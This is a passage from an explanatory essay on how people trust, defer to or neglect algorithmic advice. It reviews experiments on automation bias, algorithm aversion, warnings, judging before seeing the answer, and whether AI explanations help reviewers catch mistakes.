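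On a scale from −5 to 5, the teachers rated the algorithm well below the human colleague, with the widest gaps, of around 2 points, in the lenient version. When asked about AI grading in general, they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade (−1.03) and doubtful that it was ethical (−1.33). One asked whether AI could take account of a student's absence through illness. Yet many of them used AI in their own work, and 48 percent used it at least weekly to prepare lessons. When marks were harsh, they also scrutinised the algorithm's less closely than a colleague's, the opposite of what their stated trust would suggest.

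Why they did so is less clear. Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness makes a marker look competent. In the paper's statistical analysis, the teachers' view of the marker's ability accounts for 73 percent of the label's effect on harsh marks, and their view of its responsibility accounts for 47 percent. These shares total more than 100 percent, so they must overlap. The explanation also requires the algorithm label to raise the teachers' opinion of the marker's ability, but elsewhere the paper reports that they thought the human more able in both versions. And because teachers gave their ratings after marking, some who had left the 5 in place may have rated its source more highly to justify their decision.

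The label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or were confident with technology. Some of these group differences were too uncertain to be reliable, but they do not support the idea that staff who know technology well will automatically be better at catching its errors.

The list of right and wrong answers made the marking unusually easy. Nobody needed the algorithm's help to find the fair mark, so the researchers could isolate the effect of the label. A teacher grading a real essay has no such list, and might defer to the algorithm more or trust her own judgement more. Each teacher also corrected only one mark, so the experiment can't show how teachers would react after weeks of seeing the algorithm make mistakes.

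### Faces and fake news

In the experiment by Pearson and colleagues, some of the people judging faces believed their guidance came from humans, and others believed the same guidance came from AI. The label did not significantly affect how often they agreed with the guidance. On average, they agreed on 46.9 of the 80 faces when it was labelled human and 48.4 when it was labelled AI.

Participants were fairly good at telling when to follow the guidance. They agreed with about 30 of the 40 correct pieces of guidance and about 17 of the 40 wrong ones. But wrong guidance still led to more errors. In earlier research without guidance, people misjudged about 33 percent of such faces. Here they misjudged about 43 percent of faces with wrong guidance and about 24 percent of those with correct guidance. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was about the same as without guidance.

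Pearson and colleagues nevertheless suggest that AI guidance may be especially likely to bias people. Among people who thought the guidance came from AI, those with fewer negative views of the technology were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. The researchers found no such relationship in the group with human guidance. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between labels, because people's attitudes were not randomly assigned. The relationship may also not differ reliably between the two groups, even though it appeared in only one.

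In another experiment, students did rely more on ChatGPT than on their peers, as measured by the weight of advice. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do People Rely on ChatGPT More Than Their Peers*, gave them news articles that mixed human writing with text from GPT-2, an early language model. The students estimated how much of each article a person had written, and could revise their estimate after seeing one from ChatGPT or from a fellow student.

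ChatGPT's advice was also better than the peers' advice, so this is not quite evidence of algorithm appreciation. The students might have given equally good advice from a classmate just as much weight if they had known how good it was. In a follow-up, Fu and Hanaki added advice from linguistic experts, which students relied on more than advice from peers. Students also gave the experts' advice more weight than ChatGPT's in the follow-up, but less than ChatGPT's had received in the main experiment. The researchers think students' beliefs about AI had changed between the two experiments. If so, findings about whether people trust AI more than experts may not hold for long.

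### A new signal and a familiar test

Professionals often have to weigh a new system against a tool they have used for years. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) studied this with 372 Danish family doctors. Each doctor read descriptions of six hypothetical patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection, estimated the chance of an infection, and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. The doctor then saw a positive or negative test result and could revise both answers. Some doctors got this result from a dipstick, an ordinary urine test, and others from an AI tool that used the patient's medical records.

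Both groups learned that the test would correctly identify 80 percent of patients with an infection and 60 percent of those without one. If a doctor starts out thinking an infection is as likely as not, she would expect 100 of 200 such patients to be infected. The test would be positive for 80 of the infected patients and 40 of the uninfected ones, so a positive result raises the chance of infection to 80 in 120, or 67 percent. It would be negative for 20 infected patients and 60 uninfected ones, so a negative result lowers the chance to 20 in 80, or 25 percent. The doctor should reach the same figures whether the result comes from a dipstick or from AI.

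In practice, the doctors moved their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result, and by 7.6 points less after an AI result. Much of this difference came from doctors who barely used the AI, one of whom wrote, "I don't trust AI yet." About 34 percent of those who saw AI results changed their estimates by less than three points for most patients, compared with 7 percent of those who saw dipstick results.

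The remaining doctors reacted to a positive AI result about as strongly as to a positive dipstick. They still gave too little weight to negative AI results, although these were more informative than positive ones. Danish doctors learn in training that this dipstick is better at ruling infections out than at confirming them, but they had no such rule for the AI. As a result, doctors who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

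Some of this looks like distrust of AI, but the experiment compared the AI with a dipstick test, so it can't show whether doctors would have given more weight to a colleague's opinion of the same accuracy. It shows most clearly that telling professionals how accurate a new tool is did not make them use it like one they already knew. The doctors who ignored the AI weren't older or noticeably worse at prescribing in their real practices, but they tended to work in clinics that made less use of email and video consultations.

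### Radiologists who kept to their own view

The best evidence against the idea that experts defer to machines comes from a study by American economists, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). The economists recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays and estimate the chance that each patient had various conditions. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. Measured against the combined opinion of five senior specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists.

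When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, their own moved about 18 percent closer to the AI's, but on average their diagnoses did not improve. Clinical history, which the AI had not used, made the radiologists' estimates slightly more accurate, so they had good reason not to leave the whole decision to the AI.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used a model of how people combine evidence. It works with odds, so a 20 percent chance of disease becomes odds of 1 to 4. In simplified form:

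$$\log(\text{new odds}) = d \times \log(\text{old odds}) + b \times \log(\text{strength of the AI's evidence})$$

Here $d$ is the weight a radiologist gives to their own opinion, not Cohen's $d$, and $b$ is the weight they give to the AI. Both should be 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20 percent, and the AI provides new evidence that should multiply the odds by 4. The odds become even, and the chance rises to 50 percent. If $b$ were only 0.5, the odds would double to 1 to 2, and the chance would rise to only 33 percent. The researchers estimated that $d$ was close to 1 but $b$ was too low, which they call automation neglect.

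The AI made diagnoses worse in some cases, especially when it was uncertain or when the radiologist had been confident that the patient was healthy. Automation neglect alone cannot explain this, because a radiologist who adjusts too little to the AI's opinion still adjusts in the right direction. The researchers attribute it to a second mistake, which was treating the AI's opinion as separate evidence. A radiologist and an AI looking at the same X-ray may react to the same shadow, so the AI's opinion partly repeats what the radiologist has already seen.

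The Danish doctors made this mistake too. In a second part of their experiment, Huang and colleagues showed doctors an AI result and a dipstick result together. Doctors who read on every screen that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account changed their estimates just as much as doctors who read that the two results were independent. A professional can therefore give a machine too little weight in general and still count some of its evidence twice.

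The experiment doesn't establish algorithm aversion, because nobody gave the radiologists the same estimates under a colleague's name. They may have preferred their own opinion to anyone else's. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) similarly found, in a separate experiment, that people moved towards an AI's recommendation but partly held on to their first view, even though the AI was often more accurate. They gave the AI more weight when they believed it was more accurate.

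### When a machine gets more weight

People seem most likely to prefer a machine's advice when the task looks like calculation, the alternative is someone with no special skill, and they haven't seen the machine fail. A temporary worker checking figures for a tax office would be in roughly this position. An experienced fraud investigator with a new risk score is closer to the Danish doctors. She has methods she trusts and no training in what a low score can rule out, so she may well rely on the score too little at first. If an obviously honest claimant then gets a high score, she may stop using it, even if it is more accurate than she is.

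When neither source has an obvious advantage, people may give them about equal weight, as they did with the faces. The experiment with the Greek teachers shows that the direction of an error can change this. If benefits officials behaved like the teachers, they would overturn a program's unduly harsh decisions less often than a colleague's, but one experiment on school marks is weak evidence for that.

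Agencies can also change how much weight people give a machine's advice. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combined 89 results on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found an average effect of 0.23. In 2018, Dietvorst and his colleagues tested letting people make small adjustments to the algorithm's advice, which Fu and Hanaki note increased reliance. Greater reliance would be useful with an accurate system, but with a rule like Robodebt's averaging, it could make staff more comfortable with wrong debts.

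The third premise is therefore wrong as a general rule, but errors can last even if people trust machines no more than they trust each other. In the face experiment, people accepted about 45 percent of the wrong guidance when they thought it came from AI and about 42 percent when they thought it came from humans. A flawed program can give bad advice on every file, so officials who treated it exactly like a colleague would still let through far more of its mistakes than of the colleague's.

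## Why reviewers let a machine's errors stand

Automation bias concerns only the mistakes that an official could have caught but let through, and it takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong prompt even though other available information contradicts it. For example, an official confirms a debt that a program calculated for a former student, although payslips in the file show that the student owes nothing. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a program passes a claim that lacks a signature and the official approves it without noticing.

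Automation bias requires that evidence contradicting the program be available to the official. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, treat this as part of the concept. They call the bias weak if the official never looks at the payslips, and strong if she reads them and believes the program anyway. Weak automation bias is close to complacency, which means checking a system less than one should because it usually works. But a complacent official can go months without making a wrong decision, as long as the program makes no mistakes.

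An official who accepts the program's figure because she has no payslips and no time to ask for them isn't showing automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues apply this reasoning to reports that Israeli military analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each target that an AI system proposed. If the analysts had no time to check, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. Many of the staff who handled Robodebt cases by hand in 2015 also had too little evidence, so training them to be more alert would have achieved little.

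### Pilots and students in a simulator

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In a 1992 simulation by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist. In another simulation, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand that they could check five other signs of fire, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Afterwards, the pilots said that the warning alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

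*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without a computer aid on the same events, to find out whether people would have made such mistakes anyway. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and the button to press for each. The researchers told them that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid sometimes wasn't. Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave six false prompts.

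| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid didn't announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| False prompts followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct over all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

According to the abstract of the 1999 article, the students without the aid did better than those with it. They did better on the events that the aid missed, but the students with the aid did better over all 100 events, even though the total gives the unaided group credit for six false prompts it never received.

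These figures also give a rough estimate of how often an aid must fail before it does more harm than good. When the aid in the experiment worked, it raised the share of correct responses from 82 to 94 percent, a gain of about 13 points. When it failed, it lowered the share from 98.5 to 47 percent, a loss of about 51 points. If people behaved the same way at other failure rates, the gains and losses would balance at a failure rate of about 20 percent. The aid in the experiment failed 12 percent of the time. An aid can therefore cause automation bias and still be worth having, but the remaining errors will be concentrated in the cases it gets wrong.

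The students followed the aid even though they underrated it. It was 94 percent reliable both at announcing events and in its instructions, but their guesses averaged about 81 and 82 percent. However, those who thought it gave more false prompts made fewer errors of commission.

### Why checking fades

Divided attention can't fully explain why reviewers let a machine's errors stand. The joystick task never stopped, so students who left the gauges to the aid should have been able to steer better. But the students with the aid steered no better than the others and reported just as much effort. Later research also found automation bias in people with only one task, such as reading heart traces, so giving officials fewer distractions won't necessarily make them good reviewers.

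A good record also makes people less watchful. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in process plants, where operators mostly watched automatic controls. She cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. To keep operators alert, managers sometimes made them write down the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

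The half-hour limit applies less directly to officials, because a benefits file, unlike a warning light, stays on the desk until somebody deals with it. Another of Bainbridge's arguments fits their work better. Managers install a computer because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check its work. Operators can't repeat the computer's calculations at the same speed, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. It is unclear why their judgement should be good enough for this if it wasn't good enough for the original job.

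Operators also lose skills they don't practise. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews some evidence of this in medicine. After doctors began routinely using AI in colonoscopies, they found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4 percent. These figures come from a single before-and-after study, so something else may have caused the drop. In a benefits agency, an official who no longer works out hours of care herself may gradually stop noticing when 24 hours is too few.

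Checking takes effort, and the more accurate the system, the fewer mistakes an official finds for the same effort. Suppose a thorough check takes 15 minutes and catches every mistake. If one file in ten is wrong, she finds a mistake every two and a half hours on average, compared with every 25 hours if one in a hundred is wrong. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025, revised 2026) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, though this made their own judgement only slightly less precise.

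People may also feel that the machine shares the responsibility. In the simulator, students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. However, they answered after the task, so some may have been rationalizing their mistakes.

Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. Another 144 students worked either alone or in pairs, with both members of a pair responsible for monitoring. The pairs made about as many errors as students working alone. The second student also had to do multiplication problems, which may have distracted them, but people often work less hard in groups. In earlier research on spotting brief flashes on a screen, groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. An agency that asks two officials to sign off on each decision may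 therefore get much less than twice the checking.

### When deferring is sensible

Even an attentive official has a good reason to accept a system's answer if it is usually better than hers. Suppose a system that decides whether claimants are eligible is right 99 percent of the time, and a reviewer who judges the same files is right 90 percent of the time. There are only two possible answers, and their errors are independent. Out of 10,000 files, they would do as follows:

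| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 8,910 | 990 |
| System wrong | 90 | 10 |

They disagree about 990 + 90 = 1,080 files, and the system is wrong about 90 of those, or 8.3 percent. If $s$ is the system's accuracy and $h$ the reviewer's, the general formula is

$$P(\text{system wrong} \mid \text{they disagree}) = \frac{(1-s)\,h}{(1-s)\,h + s\,(1-h)}$$

This is above one half only when $h$ is greater than $s$. Unless the reviewer knows something about a file that makes her more reliable than usual, she should accept the system's answer. Always deferring leaves 100 wrong decisions, while always insisting on her own view would leave 1,000.

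But her accuracy varies from file to file. Suppose some files contain payslips, and she is right about 99.9 percent of those while the system stays at 99 percent. When they disagree about one of these files, the system is wrong about 91 percent of the time, so she should overrule it. Deferring would then be automation bias, though it is reasonable when she has only a general impression to set against the system's answer.

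Deferring also hides a flawed rule. Suppose the system makes 100 mistakes, one on each of the 100 amputees among the claimants, and nobody has noticed the pattern. The reviewer disagrees with the system about 90 of these files. They look to her like any other disagreement, and she knows from experience that the system is usually right. She reasonably defers each time, and every amputee who applies gets the wrong decision.

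The disagreements would reveal the flaw if somebody recorded them. The reviewer disagrees with the system on 90 percent of the amputees' files but only 10 percent of the others. A supervisor could see this difference without knowing who was right in any single case. If the reviewer just clicks "accept", the agency has no record of her doubts. Comparing the rates also works only if her errors are independent of the system's. If she works from the same form, which lists no foot problems, she may never disagree.

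### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

In 2023, Dratsch and co-authors showed radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Wrong suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, and the least experienced were the most likely to follow them. But in a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

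Language models give their advice in fluent prose, which can make a mistake sound like expert reasoning. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The doctors diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group saw only correct suggestions. For the other group, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases, the newsletter writer Patel reports. The trial's registration, reproduced by MedPath, describes these errors as subtle but serious, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

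The doctors who saw flawed suggestions scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning than those who saw correct suggestions for the same patients. Part of this gap may be due to the correct suggestions raising the other group's scores. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show how much the flawed suggestions lowered scores compared with no suggestions.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School call deferring to AI even when it is wrong "cognitive surrender." Their *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) secretly varied whether an AI assistant gave right or wrong answers, in three experiments with more than 1,300 participants and nearly 10,000 trials (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Participants accepted wrong answers about 80 percent of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*. People who consulted the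 assistant when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident. Rewards and time pressure changed how well people did overall, but wrong answers still hurt their performance. When the assistant was right, the same willingness to follow it helped people by reducing the harm from time pressure.

A reviewer can accept an answer, replace it, or say that she doesn't know and ask for more evidence. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied the last option in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They chose an AI model that almost always got these questions wrong.

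In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44 percent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3 percent. In another, average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 when AI was available, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 percent. Financial incentives helped a little. When participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with a reminder before each question, they asked for advice less often and got more answers right. But those with access to AI still declined only 8 percent of questions, while those without it declined 41 percent. The results were similar when the advice appeared without anyone asking for it.

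Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI may change the threshold at which people think they know enough to answer. A simpler explanation is that someone who can't remember a uniform has some evidence once they read a definite answer, since such answers are often right in everyday use. Several leading models answered most of the film questions correctly. A participant who thinks the advice is 75 percent likely to be right should answer, even with 10 cents at stake. The participants' mistake was to trust this particular model. They also had no gauge or payslip to contradict it, so the experiments measure deference more than automation bias in the strict sense.

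### How often the advice was wrong

The advice was wrong for 12 percent of events in the simulator, for half the patients in the flawed group of Qazi's trial, and for nearly all the film questions. Researchers plant errors because they otherwise couldn't observe enough of them. The 44 doctors made at most 264 diagnoses. If the AI had been wrong 1 percent of the time, fewer than three of those diagnoses would have involved bad advice.

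So these experiments can measure how likely a person is to accept a mistake once it appears. The harm a system does in use also depends on how often it makes mistakes, so the experiments can't measure that harm. A lower error rate may also change people's behaviour. An official who sees a wrong answer in every second file will soon grow suspicious, but one who sees one every few weeks may not. The experiments may therefore give people bad advice more often than systems in use do, and so underestimate how readily people accept it.

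The best evidence from real use is more encouraging. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of almost 106,000 women, in which radiologists either worked with AI or followed the usual procedure of two separate readings. With AI, they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their scan-reading workload fell by 44 percent. They correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups. The AI group did not have significantly more cancers discovered between screenings. The radiologists may well have missed some tumours because the AI missed them, but the women screened with AI were not worse off overall.

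Sánchez also reports a trial of open-ended diagnosis in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74, although the model scored 92 percent by itself. Like the American radiologists who gave AI too little weight, these doctors gained almost nothing from a system more accurate than they were. Reviewers can evidently fail to use good advice as well as follow bad advice, so a remedy that only makes them more suspicious may do harm.

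### Warnings and training

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the system makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had participants classify images of fictitious tissue samples as healthy or diseased. A systematically biased AI advised them on the first 60 images, and they then classified 25 more without it. The researchers wanted to see whether people would keep making the AI's mistakes once its advice stopped, as participants in one of their earlier experiments had.

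People who read that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time followed fewer of its mistakes and picked up less of its bias than people who read that it was right 80 percent of the time. In another experiment, a general warning about errors and bias in AI also reduced the bias people picked up. But participants who had both the warning and the AI still made more errors than those who worked alone. People can do well on this kind of sorting without help, so that comparison would be different for a task in which the AI outperforms them.

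The wording of a warning matters too. In Skitka's experiment with pairs, students who heard only that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges followed an average of 3.84 of six false prompts. Those who heard that they must check every instruction followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference either. The average fell to 2.59 among students who learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them.

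None of this training reduced omissions, probably because a missed event, unlike a false prompt, doesn't give people a cue to remember the warning. If an agency's program marks suspicious claims, training may help officials question the marks, but it is less likely to help them find problems in unmarked claims.

Longer courses have not solved the problem. The doctors in Qazi's trial had 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate a model's output, and flawed suggestions still misled them. All of them took the course, so the trial doesn't show whether doctors without it would have done worse.

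### Judging before seeing the answer

An agency could instead require the official to record her own decision before she sees the program's answer. She would then have to read every file, including those in which the program found nothing wrong, so the procedure should also reduce omissions. It would give a supervisor the record of disagreements that could expose a rule unfair to amputees. Sánchez recommends something similar for doctors, who would form their own hypotheses first, treat the AI's answer as one piece of evidence, and investigate any disagreement. He has not tested this proposal.

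People who commit to their own judgment first may then give the system too little weight, as the Danish family doctors did after estimating the chance of an infection for themselves. Judging first also adds work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well. An agency that buys software to save its officials the work of judging each file will be reluctant to make them do it anyway. It could still have them judge a sample of files large enough to show whether their judgments differ from the system's unusually often for one group of claimants.

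### Giving each case to a machine or a person

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky question whether people and machines should work on the same case at all. In their experiment, participants judged whether statements were true, with help from an AI that gave the probability that each one was. The AI's probabilities were calibrated. For example, about 95 percent of the statements it rated 95 percent likely to be true were true, so anyone who followed it on those statements would be right about 95 percent of the time.

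The researchers measured how often people were right at each level of AI confidence. When the AI was very confident, people who could see its answer did worse than the AI alone, because they relied too much on their own opinions. When it was unsure, people's input helped. The best arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give the rest to people. Showing people the AI's probability in those remaining cases made almost no difference to their accuracy. In a follow-up experiment, the accuracy of each arrangement was within 1.6 percentage points of the researchers' prediction.

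Under this arrangement, no reviewer has to catch rare mistakes in a long run of correct answers, and people decide the cases in which their judgement counts. Its advantage may shrink as models improve. The experiment used GPT-4o. The researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, the best arrangement would still give people a substantial share of the statements but would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI.

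Decisions about benefits differ from fact-checking because a flawed rule can give a confident answer. Suppose an AI is 97 percent sure about each of 1,000 claims and is right about 970 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. The 30 wrong answers could still concern the only 30 amputees among the claimants. If officials reviewed only the claims the AI was unsure about, they would see none of those files. An agency that divides its cases by the AI's confidence would therefore still need people to review some of the confident ones, preferably without seeing the AI's answer.

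## How explanations change trust in a machine

An official who reviews a program's decisions needs to know which ones to doubt. If the program gave reasons, she could reject a decision whose reasons don't fit the file. Researchers call the goal of following a program when it is right and rejecting its advice when it is wrong calibrated reliance.

To tell whether an explanation helps, an agency has to measure how often people accept correct advice and, separately, how often they accept wrong advice. Suppose officials review 1,000 yes-or-no decisions about benefits, and the program got 800 of them right:

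| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 560 of 800 (70%) | 600 of 800 (75%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 80 of 200 (40%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| Right final decisions | 680 (68%) | 690 (69%) |

With explanations, the officials let through 30 more of the program's mistakes but overturn 40 fewer of its correct decisions. These changes nearly cancel out, so explanations appear to make almost no difference if you look only at the last row.

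Accuracy can also rise although nobody has become better at spotting mistakes. If $a$ is the system's accuracy, $c$ the share of correct advice people accept and $w$ the share of wrong advice they accept, then

$$\text{final accuracy} = a\,c + (1-a)(1-w)$$

When $c$ and $w$ both rise by 10 percentage points, accuracy changes by $10 \times (2a-1)$ points. If the system is right 80 percent of the time, accuracy rises by 6 points, entirely because people agree more often with a system that is usually right. If the system is right half the time, accuracy doesn't change.

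### What an official might see

Suppose a program recommends refusing a student's claim. It could explain this with feature weights, which show how much each fact raised or lowered the score. Irregular income might add 0.3, and a long period at the same address might subtract 0.1. SHAP, a common method, estimates these weights by changing the facts and observing how the output changes. For a text, the program can highlight the words that most influenced its output.

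The program could also show examples, such as three similar claims and what happened to them. Or it could show a confidence score, which is its estimate of the chance that its answer is right. A language model can write a paragraph of reasons, though they may not be the reasons it produced that answer.

The official can check written reasons against the file and compare the student with the three earlier claimants. But she can't tell from the file whether irregular income should count for 0.3 or 0.1, and a confidence score doesn't help her decide where to look.

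### Agreement or understanding

By 2020, several studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained itself. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI alone would have done even better in those studies. The explanations could therefore have helped just by making people agree with the AI more often.

To rule this out, they chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for reviews and a short written argument for logic questions.

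In the beer-review task, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 percent, and those who also saw highlights for that answer reached 88 percent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over confidence scores in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

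Book reviews were an exception, where the highlights improved people's accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes in this task without help, so they may have learned to be wary of it. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

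Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that people had ignored such explanations because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. In their view, people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. If each wrong decision leads to 100 minutes of appeal work for an official, a 15-minute check is worth her time only when more than 15 percent of decisions are wrong. If an explanation cuts the check to two minutes, checking is worthwhile when more than 2 percent are wrong.

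In five studies, 731 people had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was usually right four times out of five. For some participants, it also highlighted the path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, where solving the maze alone took far more work than following the highlighted path, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits.

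Written directions such as "left, up, right" didn't help at any size. When the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent.

### Faster checks and missed mistakes

The effort of checking explains the difference between these two studies fairly well. Highlights in a beer review save little effort, since the review takes only seconds to read. But a wrong path in the maze experiment always contained visible proof of the mistake, and most explanations don't contain such proof.

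Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested quick checks without this guarantee. They asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles, such as where a study took place. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group checked them against the full article, another checked them against three passages retrieved from it, and a third read a language model's explanation.

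| | Full article | Three passages | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The last two rows are estimated from the average acceptance and accuracy that Irons and colleagues report. The groups' overall accuracy (86, 83 and 81 percent) did not differ significantly. The group with written explanations was the fastest and missed by far the most mistakes.

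A short check therefore isn't enough. The passages came from the article, so if the AI's answer was Alberta and the passage mentioned Scotland, the reader could see the conflict. The researchers had instructed the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes produced an objection instead. They had also told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. Believing the explanations was therefore more reasonable than the results suggest, and these participants couldn't open the article to check.

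These results fit an argument by Fok and Weld, cited in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), that explanations rarely help because they don't let people verify whether an answer is correct. The important measure, then, is how much effort it takes to find a mistake. A written explanation can shorten a review without making mistakes easier to find, and if it also persuades the reader that a mistake is unlikely, even a two-minute check will seem not worth doing.

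An experiment with 308 people and a set of hard factual questions supports this version of the account. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, varied whether a language model's answers came with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both:

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
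| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations led people to accept more of both the right and the wrong answers, while sources led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as calibrated reliance requires. People accepted so many wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Three of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One backed the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil with populations of 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People accepted about 70 percent of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 percent when it was consistent.

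*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of such research, draws on this experiment to distinguish features that make an answer easier to check from features that make it look more authoritative. Sources can do both, however. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and some wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. The researchers had found the links real and relevant, but an answer with poor sources might gain the same credibility.

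### When there is nothing to look up

For many decisions, such as whether a used car's asking price is reasonable, no document contains the right answer. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge such prices with advice from GPT-5.1, which was correct for about 75 percent of the cars. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent, while acceptance of wrong advice did not change significantly (60.0 to 62.3 percent). Accuracy rose by about 2.9 points, as expected from the formula above, but the study found no evidence that people had become better at telling good advice from bad. Even the most accurate group was right only 66.9 percent of the time, so its members would have done better by accepting all the advice.

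Some participants also saw the AI's separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical data. When the two verdicts agreed, people followed the overall advice more often, even though agreement did not make it more likely to be right. The researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was right 75 percent of the time whether its verdicts agreed or not. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing the conflict did not make people more careful.

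### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

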